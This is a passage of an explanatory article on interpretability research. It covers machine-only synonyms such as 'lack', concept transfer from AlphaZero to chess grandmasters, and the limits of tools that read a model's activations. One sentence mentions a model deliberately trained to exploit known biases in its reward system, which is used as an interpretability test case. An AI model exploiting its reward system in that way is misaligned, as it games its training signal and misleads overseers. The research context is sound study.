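On average, the long definitions closed 83% of the gap and the best synonyms 39%. Ordinary language therefore conveyed most of these concepts, but usually needed more than one word. People had chosen the concepts and could already describe them, which makes this result less surprising. The long definitions may also have done well partly because the model that wrote them could have drawn on the style of the answers as well as their content.

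Some of the synonyms look odd to people but work. In an early experiment, the model gave "lack" as a synonym for a word trained on single-sentence answers. Using "lack" cut the average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which is 65% of the way to the training answers' average of 1.2. It also worked on a larger Google model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, where the median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. When "lack" was used in a request for a tiramisu recipe, one answer ended "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." According to Hewitt, asking for a single sentence doesn't produce the same terse tone.

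Hewitt and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms". They are good evidence that a human word can affect a model in ways people wouldn't expect. They are weaker evidence that models have alien concepts, since terseness is a familiar idea with a strange label.

Some of the odd synonyms may be left over from the words used to initialize training. Before training, the researchers gave each new word the vector of an existing one, such as "accurate" or "single". The model's synonyms for the word about short text included "exact" and "precise", and its synonyms for the word about using "like" included "solitary" and "lone". "Solitary" and "lone" had almost no effect, but "precise" closed 48% of its gap, perhaps because asking for a precise answer tends to shorten it anyway. Testing randomly chosen words would show how often this happens.

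One concept was harder to put into words. The researchers trained a new word on answers that a Gemini model rated as more probable than a reference answer. Requests using this word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for prompts containing examples. But requests using a separate new word for "short" produced them 72% of the time, so the concept may largely be brevity.

### Teaching a machine's concepts to grandmasters

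The best evidence that people can learn a concept from a machine comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), researchers looked for concepts behind the program's plans. AlphaZero explores many possible continuations before it moves. They compared its activations along the continuation it preferred, z⁺, with those along a worse one, z⁻, and looked for a direction v with few non-zero entries such that

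v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step.

They then tested whether a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept from example positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They discarded 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games didn't account for those directions consistently better than human games did, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

Four grandmasters tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

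| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Their results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because it was so small. They also note that the players may simply have learned to look for more surprising moves. Teaching another group with AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would help rule this out.

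The researchers found the concepts hard to describe, and they gave the grandmasters no names for them. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens the black king, then retreats the bishop and later gives up its queen. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would lose. Provoking weaknesses and sacrificing pieces are familiar ideas, but the researchers say the concept combines such ideas in a new way. They describe it as using an opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, but that description would fit many chess plans, and the examples seem to have conveyed more than it did.

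This method is harder to apply to a language model. AlphaZero's search produces better and worse continuations that researchers can compare, and its chosen moves serve as the answers to the puzzles. Most writing has no single best next sentence. Unfamiliar concepts are probably also rarer in a model trained on human text. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that, even in AlphaZero, researchers could read many human chess concepts from the activations.

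### What remains unread

Lists of words leave out much of a model's content. The J-lens, which ranks the words an activation makes a model more likely to say, gives mostly uninterpretable results in roughly the first third of a model's layers. The basic version is also limited to single tokens, though *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes extensions to longer words and phrases.

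A list of words also loses the relations between them. Suppose the readout for a story contains "Anna", "thinks", "Tuesday" and "Thursday". These words don't show whether Anna thinks that Thursday's meeting is on Tuesday or that Tuesday's meeting is on Thursday. A natural language autoencoder produces sentences, which can express the difference, but it is likely to get such details wrong.

Cammarata's audits also left 2–4% of neurons unexplained. This share is small, but it doesn't measure how much those neurons matter to the model.

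### Four explanations for the remainder

Content that a tool can't put into words may be noise, or the tool may be too weak to read it. It may also be a human concept that takes a long phrase to express, or a concept that people lack. Only the last possibility would support the strongest case for new words, so it makes sense to rule out the others first.

Unlike noise, a real pattern should reappear in new texts, and changing it should affect the model more than a random change of the same size. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives and stating how uncertain it is. They note that research groups in neuroscience have reached different results from the same brain-imaging data. Finding the pattern in separately trained models would also be evidence that it isn't noise. But as Pierucci and colleagues observe, two models could share a distinction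 that people still can't describe, so agreement between models wouldn't show that the concept is a human one.

If one method can't read an activation but a second method can, the first method was at fault. The J-lens finds "spiders" in layers where the older logit lens doesn't. Similarly, an automated description of when Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron fires doesn't mention John, but the J-lens shows that the neuron adds that name. Results also depend on which layer is read. In a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit known biases in its reward system, natural language autoencoders mentioned the reward system at a layer near the middle, but not at a later one.

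Some human concepts have no everyday name but can be described exactly with a longer phrase. One example is Claude's count of the characters since the last line break. For a concept like this, a longer description should help people predict where the pattern that represents it will be active.

A pattern that represents a concept people lack would be stable and affect the model's behaviour, but even long descriptions would predict the pattern poorly. To rule out a mixture of two familiar concepts, researchers would first have to try to separate them and describe each. They could then test whether people can learn the concept from examples, as the grandmasters seem to have done.

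A prediction test could help distinguish these cases. Suppose a pattern is active in half of a set of new passages, and people have to say which half. The figures below are invented.

| With a short label | With a full page of description | After studying 200 examples | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 92% | 92% | a human concept that needs a long phrase |
| 60% | 65% | 90% | a concept people lacked but could learn |
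| 51% | 52% | 53% | noise, a weak tool, or a concept people can't learn |

The last row is the hardest to interpret. If changing the pattern has no reliable effect, noise is the best explanation. If it has a large and consistent effect, researchers should try other tools before concluding that humans can't understand the concept.

People have explained many patterns that once looked unreadable by using a better tool or a longer phrase. This is some reason to expect that people can explain the others the same way, but not a strong one, because the patterns explained so far may have been the easiest. Pierucci and colleagues have only hypothetical examples of concepts that people lack.

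Mathematics might be a good place to look for a real example of a concept that people don't yet have words for, because computers can check proofs, much as researchers marked chess puzzles against AlphaZero's choices. Researchers could compare a model's activations in successful and failed attempts at a proof, find a direction that separates them, and choose examples where it is most active. If mathematicians who studied these examples did better on new problems than those who studied other successful proofs, but still couldn't say what they had learned, they would have good reason to give it a name.
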